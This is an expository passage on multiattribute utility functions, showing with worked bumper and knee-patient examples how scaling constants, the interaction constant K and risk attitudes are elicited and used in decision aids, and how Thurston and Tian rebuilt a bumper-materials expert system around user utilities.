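For the knee patient, the right side is 1.75 × 2 = 3.5, which again makes K 2.5. Three constants of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.125 give K = 2, because 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 3. K = 0 always solves the equation, but it is the right answer only when the constants sum to 1. Otherwise a computer has to find the other solution above −1. That solution is positive if the constants sum to less than 1 and between −1 and 0 if they sum to more than 1.

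According to *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, a builder needs only as many assumptions as there are attributes to use this form, and each assumption involves either a trade-off between two attributes or gambles on one. The paper applies the method to a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport. In Keeney's 1975 version of the theorem, one attribute must be utility independent of all the others, and each pair containing that attribute must be preferentially independent of the rest.

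This saving limits the preferences the formula can represent. A single K governs every interaction, so if the user especially wants good pain relief and good movement together, the formula implies the same kind of preference for every other pair of attributes.

### Risk attitude in the curves and in K

Risk attitude enters the formula in two places. One is the curvature of each single-attribute function. Suppose the patient rates pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst) and finds a certain pain level of 6 exactly as good as an equal chance of 0 or 10. Then u₁(6) = 0.5, and the patient is risk-averse about pain because the gamble's average is only 5. When movement stays at one level, the formula only stretches and shifts u₁, so choices between gambles on pain alone depend on that curve and not on the constants.

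K also represents risk attitude, and it matters when both attributes are uncertain. Suppose an operation has an equal chance of fixing both knee pain and stiffness or neither. A second treatment has an equal chance of ending the pain but leaving the knee stiff, or restoring movement but leaving the pain. Each offers a 50 percent chance of complete pain relief and a 50 percent chance of full movement. The operation has an expected utility of 0.5 for every user, while the second treatment has an expected utility of half the sum of the user's two scaling constants.

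| Patient | k₁ | k₂ | K | Operation (both or neither) | Second treatment (one or the other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to play tennis again | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Treats the two problems separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fears being left with both problems | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.71 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The tennis player should have the operation, because either problem alone would keep them off the court. The attributes are complements for this patient, so ending the pain adds 0.3 to utility if the knee stays stiff and 0.6 if it moves freely. The third patient should choose the second treatment. The attributes are substitutes for this patient, so ending the pain adds 0.6 if the knee is stiff but only 0.3 if it moves freely. Any user whose two constants sum to more than 1 prefers a coin toss between (best, worst) and (worst, best) to one between (best, best) and (worst,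 worst). The preference reverses if the constants sum to less than 1.

All three patients could have straight-line utility curves for pain and for movement. A questionnaire about gambles on pain alone would then classify them all as risk-neutral, and an aid that used the additive formula with equal constants would report a tie to each of them. So a builder who lets users adjust their "risk tolerance" on only one attribute at a time still makes part of the risk judgment for them.

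*Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* describes multivariate risk aversion as a type of risk aversion found only in utility functions with more than one attribute. Of the three separable forms it considers, only the one with a negative K has this property, and the additive form does not. *Multiattribute Utility Satisfying a Preference for Combining Good with Bad* extends the idea to people who always prefer pairing good gambles with bad ones to pairing good with good and bad with bad. If they also prefer more of every attribute, their utility function should be a weighted average of exponential functions, and they will be averse to any risk that spans several attributes.

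### Scaling constants are not importance weights

The constants k₁ = 0.3 for pain and k₂ = 0.4 for movement each measure the value of going from the worst level to the best, so they depend on which levels the builder chose as worst and best. If a range changes, its constant must change too, even though the patient's preferences haven't. The larger constant for movement therefore doesn't mean that movement in general is more important to the patient than pain.

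Suppose a patient with an infection would pay $30 to be ill for one day less, at any cost and length of illness under consideration. The available drugs take 5 to 15 days to work and cost $0 to $300. The ten-day range is worth $300, the same as the full range of cost, so with an additive function the constants are 0.5 for time and 0.5 for cost. If the pharmacy stops stocking drugs that cost more than $150, the cost range is worth only five days of illness, and the constants become 2/3 for time and 1/3 for cost.

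An aid that kept the old constants with the new range would value avoiding ten days of illness at only $150, or $15 a day. Given a choice between a $120 drug that works in 5 days and a free one that works in 10, it would wrongly recommend the free drug, with a score of 0.75 against 0.60. The patient would pay up to $150 to recover five days sooner, so the faster drug is the better choice. With the correct constants, it scores 0.73 against 0.67.

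For the same reason, a builder can't get scaling constants by asking users to rate the importance of cost from 1 to 10. The question has no definite answer until the user knows which costs are being compared. A builder also can't copy constants from one aid to another that covers different options.

In the multiplicative form, K also changes with the ranges. If the best pain relief available to the tennis player had a u₁ of only 0.5, the constants would become 0.21 for pain and 0.57 for movement, and K would fall from 2.5 to 1.75. The constant for movement would rise even though the player feels no differently about movement. K would stay positive because narrowing a range can't turn complements into substitutes.

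### Diminishing value and risk attitude proper

A value function ranks sure outcomes, and any numbers that put them in the right order will do. A utility function must also rank gambles, so its curvature has meaning. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, argue that this curvature combines how quickly extra amounts lose their value to a person with how the person feels about taking chances.

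Dyer and Sarin give the example of someone who finds three oranges as good as an equal chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble's average is four oranges, so this person is risk-averse by the usual definition. But if they value going from no oranges to three exactly as much as going from three to eight, then three oranges are halfway in value between none and eight, which equals the gamble's average value. The person values each additional orange less, and the risk itself makes no difference to them. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk neutral.

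A measurable value function, v, separates attitude to risk from strength of preference by measuring how strongly a person prefers one sure outcome to another. A person is relatively risk-averse if their certainty equivalent for an even gamble is below the outcome halfway in value between the gamble's two outcomes. If that halfway outcome is three oranges, someone with a certainty equivalent of two is relatively risk-averse. Someone with a certainty equivalent of three and a half is relatively risk-seeking, even though they are still risk-averse by the usual definition.

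For smooth functions, Dyer and Sarin compare two measures of curvature, −u″/u′ for utility and −v″/v′ for value, where one prime marks the slope and two primes mark the rate at which the slope changes. A person is relatively risk-averse wherever the first measure is larger. This is a problem for builders who treat risk neutrality as a neutral default. A user who values each extra dollar less than the one before but chooses by average payoff must be relatively risk-seeking, because some liking for risk has to offset the diminishing value.

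K also reflects both the user's value function and their risk attitude. Suppose that, for one user, two attributes each contribute half of the total value and do not interact when outcomes are certain. This user is cautious about overall value, and finds an outcome halfway up the value scale as good as a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst. An outcome with one attribute at its best and the other at its worst is halfway up the scale, so both scaling constants are 2/3 and K is −0.75. K is negative here entirely because of the user's risk attitude. Abbas (2011), in *Decomposing the Cross Derivatives of a Multiattribute Utility Function into Risk Attitude*, separates the interaction between attributes into a part from risk attitude toward value and a part from the value function itself.

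Dyer and Sarin acknowledge that the distinction is unnecessary for an aid that only ranks gambles, because the utility function already contains both parts. It matters when a builder takes the parts from different people. In some applications, analysts elicit each attribute's utility function from a different expert, so the combined function mixes their attitudes to risk. Dyer and Sarin would ask the experts only for measurable value functions and apply the decision maker's risk attitude afterward. The separation might also help a user who can answer questions about gambles on a car's cost but not on its appearance. The builder could work out the user's relative risk attitude from cost and apply it to appearance, provided that relative risk attitude is the same for every attribute. Dyer and Sarin offered that only as a conjecture.

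*The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* offers some evidence that the two are distinct. It describes a field study that measured both in 253 farmers facing uncertain prices, in two consecutive years, and found that they were different constructs. Strength of preference is difficult to measure. A builder can check a utility function against choices between gambles, but Dyer and Sarin concede that no observed choice can verify a person's direct report that one improvement matters as much as another.

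### When independence fails

Real preferences may satisfy the independence conditions only roughly. Keeney suggests that the additive and multiplicative forms can still be good approximations, and considers them the practical choices for four or more attributes. Abbas is less confident, and reports a sensitivity analysis in which using the multiplicative form for attributes that did not satisfy utility independence could make about 25 percent of decisions wrong, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The analysis covers one mathematical family of dependent preferences, so it doesn't give an error rate for real users, but an error that large would justify asking the user a few questions to test for utility independence.

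Sometimes the simplest way to remove an interaction between attributes is to choose different ones. For example, a couple's two salaries are substitutes, and total household income can replace both. A builder should also drop any attribute that matters only because it affects another. In Abbas's example, a house buyer who cares about total cost has no separate reason to care about maintenance cost, and including both would count the same money twice.

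If each attribute is utility independent of the rest but groups of attributes are not, the multilinear form applies. It gives every combination of attributes its own constant. For three attributes, it is

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

The multilinear form allows one pair of attributes to be complements while another pair are substitutes. It needs up to 2ⁿ − 1 constants for n attributes, which is 7 for three attributes, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten. This is manageable with few attributes. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem fitted the form to the judgments of 20 US Air Force pilots about how safe it was to land, given the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the remaining fuel. Each pilot then chose the better of two situations in 40 pairs, and the researchers considered the formula's match with these choices satisfactory.

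The multilinear form still can't represent a user like Abbas's cancer patient, whose risk aversion about money changes with health. Gonzales and Perny give a simpler example. A diner prefers lamb to vegetables with red wine, likes the two equally with white, and ranks beef last with either wine. No multilinear function fits these preferences, though they are reasonable.

A generalized additive model adds up functions of small, overlapping groups of attributes. For a whole meal, one function could cover the starter and main course, another the main course and wine, and a third the dessert. With five choices for each of the four parts, a complete table would need 625 utilities, while these three functions need 25 + 25 + 5 = 55. Attributes within a group can interact in any way. However, Gonzales and Perny consider it unreasonable to elicit a function of more than three attributes, and *Preference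 Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility* describes elicitation as much more complex than for a purely additive model.

One of several other methods Abbas surveys starts with a value function for outcomes that are certain and then elicits a single utility function over value, so it needs no independence conditions. In an example adapted from Howard, the value of a life is consumption multiplied by a power of health. Applying an exponential utility function to that value makes risk aversion about consumption vary with health. The user must be able to state trade-offs across the whole range of outcomes but has to consider gambles on only one measure, which can be money.

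Another method allows preferences between gambles to change once as wealth increases. A house buyer may prefer one gamble on home quality when poor and a different one when rich, but never switch back as wealth increases further. Abbas and Bell call this one-switch independence. The decision aid's builder elicits one utility curve for home quality at the lowest level of wealth and one at the highest, plus a function that blends gradually from the first curve to the second as wealth increases.

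A third method uses utility copulas, which Abbas adapted from the copulas statisticians use to join separate probability distributions. The builder elicits a curve for each attribute with the others held at their best or worst levels, then joins the curves with a function that has an adjustable parameter for how the attributes interact. The multiplicative form is a special case. Different parameter values fit the same curves but imply different trade-offs, so the builder must also ask the user about some trade-offs to choose a value.

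## How a user's utility function is elicited, question by question

The multiplicative form needs one curve and one scaling constant for each attribute, all of which must come from the user's answers. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, called this the weakest link in applying decision analysis to problems with several goals. Analysts already had good ways to define a problem and estimate probabilities, and the rest was fairly simple once they had a utility function.

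The steps below use an example with invented figures. Two buyers are each choosing between a plain and a covered bumper for a car. The plain bumper costs $60 for certain and is the worst-looking one available. The covered bumper looks better, but the supplier hasn't set its price, which is equally likely to be $50 or $90. Each buyer answers four questions. Their answers differ only on the question about a gamble on cost, where one buyer is risk-neutral and the other is risk-averse.

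### Attributes, ranges and independence

The builder first finds out what matters to the user. People asked to list what matters to them may leave things out, so Steward, in *Utility Assessment Based on Individualized Patient Perspectives*, proposes asking patients to compare people they know. A patient thinks of three people, such as their father, their best male friend and that friend's father, and says what two of them have in common that makes them healthier than the third. Each answer becomes an attribute with a healthy end and an unhealthy end, and the patient then names any levels in between. This can reveal concerns that few other patients share and that a standard list of attributes would omit.

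The wording of an attribute can determine whether the independence conditions hold. *MAUD*, the manual for an early elicitation program (Humphreys and Wisudha, 1981), describes a person looking for a home near a large city. This person prefers a farm an hour's drive from work to an apartment 20 minutes away if there is a fast train nearby, but prefers the apartment if there isn't. The trade-off between type of home and driving time therefore depends on a third attribute. Replacing "time to drive to work" with "time to travel to work" removes this dependence, because the new attribute already accounts for the train.

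The builder then sets the worst and best level of each attribute. In the bumper example, cost runs from $100 (worst) to $40 (best), and appearance runs from the plain bumper to the best finish on offer. McManus and Ross (2004), in *"SSPARC Book" Material for Lecture 4*, a draft text for a course on designing space systems, recommend setting the worst level at the limit of what the user would still consider. The builder can then drop any option worse than that. They also advise against attributes whose best level lies in the middle of the range, which make both the questions and the formula harder to use. The builder can often redefine such an attribute or split it in two.

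The next step is to test for utility independence by asking the user about one gamble on cost at three levels of appearance and one gamble on appearance at three costs.

### The curve for each attribute

The builder can use certainty-equivalent questions to find each buyer's utility curve for cost. The builder asks what sure cost would be as good as a coin flip between paying $40 and paying $100, for bumpers that look the same. The risk-neutral buyer says $70, which is the average. The risk-averse buyer says $83, and so would pay up to $13 more than the average to avoid the chance of paying $100. If $40 is given a utility of 1 and $100 a utility of 0, then $70 has a utility of 0.5 for the risk-neutral buyer, and $83 does for the risk-averse buyer.

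The builder can find more points by dividing the range again. For the risk-averse buyer, the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between $40 and $83 has a utility of 0.75, and that of a coin flip between $83 and $100 has a utility of 0.25. Abdellaoui and Gonzales call this the fractile method and describe it as the most popular way to elicit a single-attribute function. The builder can instead give the better outcome a probability p in every gamble, so that the first answer has a utility of p and the next two have utilities of p² and 2p − p². The trade-off method is an alternative that still works for people who distort probabilities.

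A builder who is willing to assume a shape for the curve needs fewer points. If the buyer's attitude to a gamble of a given size is the same at every level of cost, the curve must be either a straight line or an exponential. It is convenient to measure cost by how far it falls below the worst level:

s = (100 − cost) / 60.

This makes s equal to 0 at $100 and 1 at $40. The exponential curve is then

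u = (1 − e^(−cs)) / (1 − e^(−c)),

where e is about 2.718 and c sets how sharply the curve bends. At $83, s is 0.283, and the curve gives a utility of 0.5 when c is 2. The risk-averse buyer's curve is therefore

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2)),

which corresponds to a risk tolerance of $30. The risk-neutral buyer's curve is the straight line u = s.

One more question can test the assumed shape. On this exponential curve, the certainty equivalent of any coin flip between two costs $40 apart is about $6 above their midpoint. The risk-averse buyer should therefore answer about $66 for a flip between $40 and $80, and about $86 for one between $60 and $100. A buyer who answers $61 and $95 is much more cautious at higher costs and needs a different curve.

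Appearance has no dollar scale, so a buyer can't easily name a look that is as good as a gamble. A probability-equivalent question keeps the outcomes fixed and varies the chance. For the same cost, the buyer can have the covered bumper's appearance for sure, or take a gamble that gives the best finish with probability p and the plain bumper's appearance otherwise. Both buyers are indifferent when p is 25 percent, so the covered bumper's appearance has a utility of 0.25. Steward presents a similar question to patients as an imaginary potion that could raise them to the best level of an attribute or leave them at the worst.

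Few people can name such a probability immediately, so interviewers usually narrow the range through a series of choices. McManus and Ross reproduce one such interview from the planning of X-TOS, a satellite mission to study the upper atmosphere. Kevin Ray of the Air Force Research Laboratory answered as a proxy for the scientists who would use the data. One attribute was the range of latitudes the data covered, from 0 to 180 degrees. The software presented a choice between two options. The first was a satellite with a 50 percent chance of covering 30 degrees and a 50 percent chance of covering none. The second was a sensor on an imaginary boat, which would cover all 180 degrees unless a seamen's strike kept it in port.

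Ray chose the boat when its chance of sailing was 45 percent and the satellite when that chance was 10 percent. He then chose the boat at 35 percent, the satellite at 20 percent, and the boat at 30 and 25 percent. The software stopped there and recorded indifference at 22.5 percent, because its makers assumed the method was accurate to five percentage points at best. For Ray, a 50 percent chance of 30 degrees was therefore as good as a 22.5 percent chance of the best result, which gives 30 degrees a utility of 0.225 / 0.5 = 0.45. The makers kept both options uncertain because people tend to treat sure outcomes differently from likely ones.

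### The scaling constants

Two kinds of question can supply the scaling constants. In the first, described by Keeney and Sicherman, the user compares a sure outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The builder asks each buyer to imagine choosing between paying $40 for a bumper that looks as bad as the plain one and taking a gamble that gives the best finish for $40 with probability p, and the worst appearance for $100 otherwise. Both buyers are indifferent when p is 0.6. The gamble's expected utility is p, so k(cost) = 0.6. When the builder replaces the sure outcome with the best finish for $100, both buyers are indifferent when p is 0.5, so k(appearance) = 0.5.

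No further question is needed for the master constant:

K = (1 − 0.6 − 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5) = −1/3.

K is negative, so a low cost and a good appearance are substitutes for these buyers.

In the other kind of question, the user compares sure outcomes. The builder could ask the risk-neutral buyer what price for a plain-looking bumper would be as good as paying $100 for the best finish. This buyer should say $50, because k(appearance) is 5/6 of k(cost) and $50 has a utility of 5/6 on the cost curve. That answer gives only the ratio of the two constants. Abdellaoui and Gonzales add a second comparison, which here asks what price for the best finish would be as good as paying $40 for a plain-looking bumper. The answer should be $88, which has a utility of 0.2 on the cost curve. With the best finish, total utility rises from k(appearance) at $100 to 1 at $40, and $88 is a fifth of the way up. Hence

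k(cost) = k(appearance) + 0.2 × (1 − k(appearance)).

Together with the ratio, this gives 0.6 and 0.5 again. Analysts often use both kinds of question with the same person.

The risk-averse buyer has the same scaling constants but should answer these two questions with about $62 and $94. For this buyer, the best finish at $100 is worth $38 more than the plain look, compared with $50 for the risk-neutral buyer. Two people with equal constants can therefore make different trade-offs between sure outcomes if their curves differ.

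Keeney and Sicherman objected that the usual questions asked people about extremes, such as every attribute at its best or its worst. Analysts used these questions because the resulting equations were easy to solve by hand. In principle, any two options the user finds equally good give an equation, and a builder can solve for all the unknown constants with as many independent equations as there are constants. Keeney and Sicherman meant their program to remove much of the difficulty by doing the calculations.

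### Choosing the bumper

The buyers' constants give the utility function

U = 0.6 × u(cost) + 0.5 × u(appearance) − 0.1 × u(cost) × u(appearance).

The last coefficient is K × 0.6 × 0.5. For the plain bumper, the utility of appearance is 0, so U is 0.6 × u(cost). For the covered bumper, the utility of appearance is 0.25, and the formula simplifies to

U = 0.125 + 0.575 × u(cost).

| | Risk-neutral buyer | Risk-averse buyer |
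|---|---|---|
| Utility of paying $50 | 0.833 | 0.938 |
| Utility of paying $60 | 0.667 | 0.852 |
| Utility of paying $70 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| Utility of paying $90 | 0.167 | 0.328 |
| **Plain bumper at a sure $60** | 0.400 | 0.511 |
| **Covered bumper at $50 or $90** | 0.4125 | 0.489 |
| **Covered bumper at a sure $70** | 0.4125 | 0.545 |

The risk-neutral buyer's cost utilities for $50 and $90 average 0.5, so the covered bumper scores 0.125 + 0.575 × 0.5 = 0.4125 and is the better choice. The risk-averse buyer's cost utilities average 0.633, which gives the covered bumper a score of 0.489 and makes the plain one the better choice. Scores can be compared only within a column, so the risk-averse buyer's higher scores don't mean that this buyer likes either bumper more.

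The last row separates the buyers' attitude to risk from the difference in their trade-offs. If the covered bumper cost a sure $70, its average price, both buyers should choose it. The risk-averse buyer therefore rejects it only because its price is uncertain. This buyer would accept the covered bumper at any sure price up to about $74, but considers an even chance of paying $50 or $90 as bad as paying a sure $76.

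### Checking the answers

Four answers are just enough to fix each buyer's utility function, so they can't contradict one another, and the builder has to ask more questions to find mistakes. The comparisons between sure outcomes are useful for this. If the risk-averse buyer said $50 when the utility function predicts $62, either one of the earlier answers would be wrong or the formula wouldn't fit. Wellman (1985) remarked in *Reasoning About Preference Models* that elicitation procedures generally stop after the minimum number of questions because further ones inevitably produce contradictions. When answers conflict, the builder can either ask the user to reconsider or choose the constants that best fit all the answers.

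Users can also find mistakes when they see the results. After reviewing his first interview, Ray realized he had put too little emphasis on the satellite's lifetime, which mattered because the data needed to cover daily, yearly and solar cycles. He raised its scaling constant from 0.1, the lowest, to 0.3, the second highest. He also lowered the constant for how quickly the data would arrive, from 0.15 to 0.1. These changes raised K from 0.07 to 0.28, but McManus and Ross still considered the utility function very close to a weighted sum. In another satellite study, K was −0.998, and every competitive design scored between 0.99 and 0.99999. The ranking was still valid, but the scores were hard to interpret and impossible to present.

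A sensitivity analysis then shows how much each answer could change before the recommendation would change. The table lists the four questions the bumper buyers answered. Each row changes one answer and keeps the others fixed, with K recalculated where necessary.

| Question | Answer | Risk-averse buyer should switch to covered if it is | Risk-neutral buyer should switch to plain if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
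| What sure cost is as good as a coin flip between $40 and $100? | $83 (risk-averse), $70 (risk-neutral) | below $74 | above $74 |
| What chance of the best finish, otherwise the plain look, is as good as the covered bumper's look? | 0.25 | above 0.30 | below 0.22 |
| What chance of the best outcome, otherwise the worst, is as good as paying $40 for the worst look? (k for cost) | 0.6 | below 0.54 | above 0.64 |
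| What chance of the best outcome, otherwise the worst, is as good as paying $100 for the best look? (k for appearance) | 0.5 | above 0.74 | below 0.40 |

The risk-averse buyer's answer about the coin flip is $9 from the point where the advice changes, so the builder can be fairly confident about it. The constant for cost deserves another question, because if the interview is accurate only to five percentage points, the risk-neutral buyer's true constant could be 0.65, which would make the plain bumper the right choice. That mistake would not cost this buyer much, though. The covered bumper is the buyer's better choice only while its average price is below about $71.30, so at $70 its advantage is worth about $1.30.

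### Early programs

The first programs helped an analyst with the calculations. *Development of Interactive Support Systems for Multiobjective Decision Analysis under Uncertainty* (Seo, Nishizaki and Hamamoto, 2007) describes MANECON, a 1971 collection of programs that guided users through questions about preferences and probabilities, but only for decisions with one attribute. Keeney and Sicherman's MUFCAP handled several attributes and had commands for building the utility function, eliciting curves and trade-offs, comparing options and running a sensitivity analysis. An analyst could also elicit a utility function for a small group of attributes and then treat the group as a single attribute in a larger function. Each group adds a constant, which lets the trade-off between two attributes depend on a third. Analysts used a successor to MUFCAP, written by Seo and a colleague, to study the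 regional effects of a high-speed railway in Japan, with 269 attributes arranged in nine levels.

MAUD, the program that Humphreys and Wisudha describe, conducted the interview itself. An analyst was supposed to agree with the user on the options and the goal beforehand and could discuss the printed record afterward. In Humphreys and Wisudha's main example, a campaign planner named Frances used MAUD to choose among four videotaped cola advertisements, called Party, Bermuda, Hair, and Fish and Chip Shop.

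MAUD showed Frances three advertisements at a time and prompted her to say how one differed from the other two. She first answered that Party was about a "pickup situation" and the other two were about "established couples". She rated all four advertisements from 1 to 9 between these extremes, then gave the rating of an ideal advertisement. When her preferences on two scales were very similar, MAUD prompted her to say whether the scales meant the same thing to her. She said that "more exciting" and "lots of action" did, and replaced both with "involving". Similar preferences alone don't justify merging two scales. Humphreys and Wisudha point out that faster cars may also be more comfortable, yet a buyer can care about speed and comfort separately.

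Frances ended up with five attributes, and MAUD needed four series of gambles to find their weights. In one series, she chose between a sure advertisement with the best jokes and the worst romantic situation, and a gamble between the best of both and the worst of both. The chance of getting the best of both started at 90 percent and fell in steps of ten points until Frances preferred the sure advertisement, at 70 percent. The weights MAUD printed match a point of indifference halfway between the last two steps, here 75 percent, so jokes received three times the weight of the romantic situation. "Involving" had the largest weight (0.45), followed by appeal to both boys and girls (0.37). Party scored highest at 0.98, and Fish and Chip Shop came second at 0.38.

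MAUD used only the additive formula, so it had no K. Additive weights must sum to 1, so the last weight follows from the others and needs no series of gambles, but the resulting weights can be wrong. If an additive program asked the bumper buyers only about the constant for cost, it would get 0.6 and give appearance the remaining 0.4, although the buyers would have answered 0.5. The risk-neutral buyer's two bumpers would then tie at 0.400. MAUD also scored each advertisement linearly by its distance from the ideal rating. It never asked Frances about a gamble on a single attribute, so it could not detect the kind of risk aversion that separates the two bumper buyers.

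Wellman's Utility Reasoning Package automated a different part of the analyst's work, choosing the form of the utility function. It took general statements about preferences as input. Given that more years of life are better and that a patient's risk attitude is constant, it derived an exponential function and determined which signs the function's parameters could have. Wellman expected that another program would often supply these statements, because few users know enough utility theory to enter them.

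The package could sometimes eliminate options before anyone had specified a complete utility function. Wellman applied it to the real case of a 72-year-old man with a large abdominal aneurysm and diseased arteries in his heart and neck. His doctors had considered seven strategies. Leaving the aneurysm alone gave him a life expectancy of 2.7 years, and the best strategy, which included treating the other conditions first if tests supported it, gave him 7.4. Assuming only that more life is better, the package ruled out four of the seven, because for each of them some other strategy gave at least as good a chance of living beyond any given time. Leaving the aneurysm alone was not ruled out, despite its low average, because it was the only strategy without an immediate risk of death in surgery. A patient extremely averse to that risk might still choose it.

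For decisions with several attributes, the package could only suggest a form for the utility function, and the analyst had to transfer it to a program such as MUFCAP to get any numbers. Wellman designed, but did not build, a method for the package that would have asked people only which of two gambles they preferred, because finding an exact point of indifference strains their judgment. Each choice would have narrowed the range of possible utility functions.

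### How long the interview takes

Ray made six choices to fix one point on one curve. At that rate, the four answers in the bumper example would take 24 choices. Testing utility independence at two more levels of each attribute would add four points and another 24 choices, not counting consistency checks. Each additional attribute needs at least one point for its curve and one for its scaling constant.

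Steward reports that assessing an individual patient's utilities takes two hours, requires a highly trained expert and usually leaves the patient in tears, because the questions are about outcomes such as their own death. A staff member at a medical center famous for decision analysis had done it only a few dozen times. If the possible outcomes changed, the expert had to start again. Steward wanted to elicit the patient's general attributes of health partly so that the answers could be reused.

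McManus and Ross found that about half of the potential interviewees in their projects were unsuitable. Some could not take imaginary choices like the boat seriously, and others were too close to one part of the problem. Those who remained were technically knowledgeable and had experience of satellite projects, so members of the public may do no better.

Newer tools are much faster. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* describes a health survey that people complete alone in about seven minutes. The researchers tried it with 50 people in the United Kingdom and obtained a utility function for each. These functions predicted 80 percent of the participants' choices in a separate set of comparisons. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* presents a prototype that adapts the method for a patient and clinician to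 use during a consultation.

The survey saves time by replacing gambles with rankings and ratings. In the version described in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, people rank the most severe health problems from worst to least bad. They then rate, from 0 to 100, the value of improving each aspect of health from its worst level to its best, and rate the levels in between. A final step places the results on a scale from death to full health. These answers show how a patient trades pain against mobility, for example, but not the patient's attitude to risk. A decision aid comparing a risky operation with a safer treatment would have to measure that separately.

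## Replacing the risk assumptions in an expert system: the car bumper study

An existing expert system usually has no place for a utility function elicited from the user, because the experts' own assumptions about preferences are mixed into the rules. To address this, Thurston and Tian (1991), in *A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System*, built an expert system that chose materials for car bumpers, then rebuilt it around the user's own utility function. The users were engineers who design bumpers.

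Thurston had already applied multiattribute utility to car materials. *A Materials Selection Tool for Automotive Structural and Body Skin Systems* (1988) compares designs on attributes such as capital cost, cost per piece, weight and corrosion resistance. *Multiattribute utility analysis in design management* (1990) reports trials at five car companies in the United States and Europe, but treats the results of each design as certain. The bumper study accounted for uncertainty about those results and added a set of expert rules.

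As an example of the assumptions they wanted to remove, Thurston and Tian describe an expert rule for choosing between a traditional part and an innovative one. The rule might be based on the assumption that a mass producer won't accept an innovative part with a very uncertain manufacturing cost, even if the part has some advantages. That may well be true of most mass producers, but the system would never present the innovative part as an option to one that would accept the risk.

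### The conventional system

A bumper has up to three components. The beam, traditionally steel or aluminum, passes the force of a collision to the car's frame. An energy absorber absorbs low-speed impacts without lasting damage. It can be a hydraulic device, a plastic column that collapses, or plastic foam. The fascia is an optional plastic cover made of either thermoset, which hardens permanently, or thermoplastic, which softens again when heated.

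Thurston and Tian took their rules from interviews with bumper engineers and materials manufacturers, and from trade and technical publications. They wrote the system in OPS5, a programming language for rule-based systems. The user filled in a menu describing the bumper (such as its shape, finish and impact rating), the vehicle (its weight, type and cost range) and the production plan (yearly volume, run length and lead time).

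The system then applied three kinds of rules. Configuration rules excluded combinations of materials that don't work together. Design restriction rules excluded materials that couldn't meet the stated requirements, such as a plastic that a factory couldn't produce in the required volume by the deadline. If more than one material was left for a component, an applicability rule picked one.

The system also classified the job by the vehicle's weight, type and cost range. In effect, it profiled engineers by visible traits, giving an engineer who worked on a truck the preferences that the experts associated with truck designers.

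### Separating objective from subjective rules

To rebuild the system, Thurston and Tian separated its objective rules from its subjective ones. An objective rule allows or forbids an option for mechanical, structural or manufacturing reasons, and experts typically agree on it. A subjective rule is based on an assumption about how the user would value an option, including how the user feels about uncertainty.

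Most of the subjective rules were applicability rules, while the configuration and design restriction rules were mainly objective. One would expect applicability rules to reflect preferences, because they are used only when several materials have already met the technical requirements. The choice among those materials then has to depend on something other than feasibility.

A single rule could contain both kinds of content. Suppose a rule read, "If the vehicle is a truck and the lead time is under two years, use no fascia." The lead-time condition could be technical, if the molds for a fascia take two years to make, but the truck condition is a guess about what truck designers want. Thurston and Tian kept only the objective conditions, so they would change this invented rule to "If the lead time is under two years, reject any fascia."

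The old rules selected one material for each component, whereas the rebuilt rules only rejected infeasible materials. This left the system with a longer list of possible bumpers, which it ranked with the user's utility function. Thurston and Tian point out that the change makes the system easier to update. When a new plastic comes onto the market, the builder adds its minimum performance levels and the combinations it can't be part of, but doesn't need to add rules about when to prefer it to each older material.

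### Expected utility with uncertain costs

The rebuilt system elicited the user's utility function with a series of lottery questions, which the user answered by clicking on the preferred option. It combined the answers in the multiplicative form, rearranged here to give U directly:

U = [(1 + K k₁u₁)(1 + K k₂u₂) … (1 + K kₙuₙ) − 1] / K.

When Thurston and Tian first state this formula, they put the −1 outside the part divided by K. The error shifts all of a user's scores by the same amount, so it wouldn't change a ranking, but the scores would no longer run from 0 to 1.

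For uncertain attributes, the system calculated each attribute's expected utility separately and substituted it for u₁, u₂ and so on in the formula, so it did not have to evaluate every combination of cost, weight and performance. This shortcut is exact if the attributes are statistically independent, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values.

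The user described each uncertain attribute with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that project planners use for uncertain completion times. It needs a lowest value L, a highest value H and a most likely value. Two further numbers, p and q, set its shape:

most likely value = L + (H − L) × (p − 1) / (p + q − 2)

average = L + (H − L) × p / (p + q).

Suppose a bumper will cost between $50 and $90, most likely $60. The values p = 2 and q = 4 fit this description and give an average of about $63. The values p = 3 and q = 7 also fit, but they give an average of $62 and make costs near the extremes less likely. So the user must supply one more piece of information, such as the average or the value of p. If p and q are both 1, every cost in the range is equally likely.

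The shape of this curve can change the recommendation. The risk-averse buyer in the earlier bumper example would pay up to about $74 for the covered bumper, but rejected it because an even chance of paying $50 or $90 was as bad as paying $76 for certain. If every price from $50 to $90 were equally likely, the average would still be $70, but the uncertain price would be only as bad as paying $72 for certain, so the buyer should accept. A poor cost estimate can therefore do as much harm as a wrong risk attitude, and users of this system supplied both the estimate and the attitude. That is reasonable for an engineer who knows the factory, but few patients could estimate the risks of an operation.

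### The truck result

Thurston and Tian compared the two systems using a truck bumper as the example. The conventional system treated truck designers as consistently risk-averse and willing to spend very little on better performance or lower weight. Thurston and Tian entered two utility functions into the rebuilt system, one for this typical user and another for an atypical user who was much less risk-averse.

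| | Conventional system | Rebuilt system, typical user | Rebuilt system, atypical user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascia | None | None | Thermoset |
| Energy absorber | None | None | Foam |
| Beam | Stamped steel | Stamped steel | Stamped steel |
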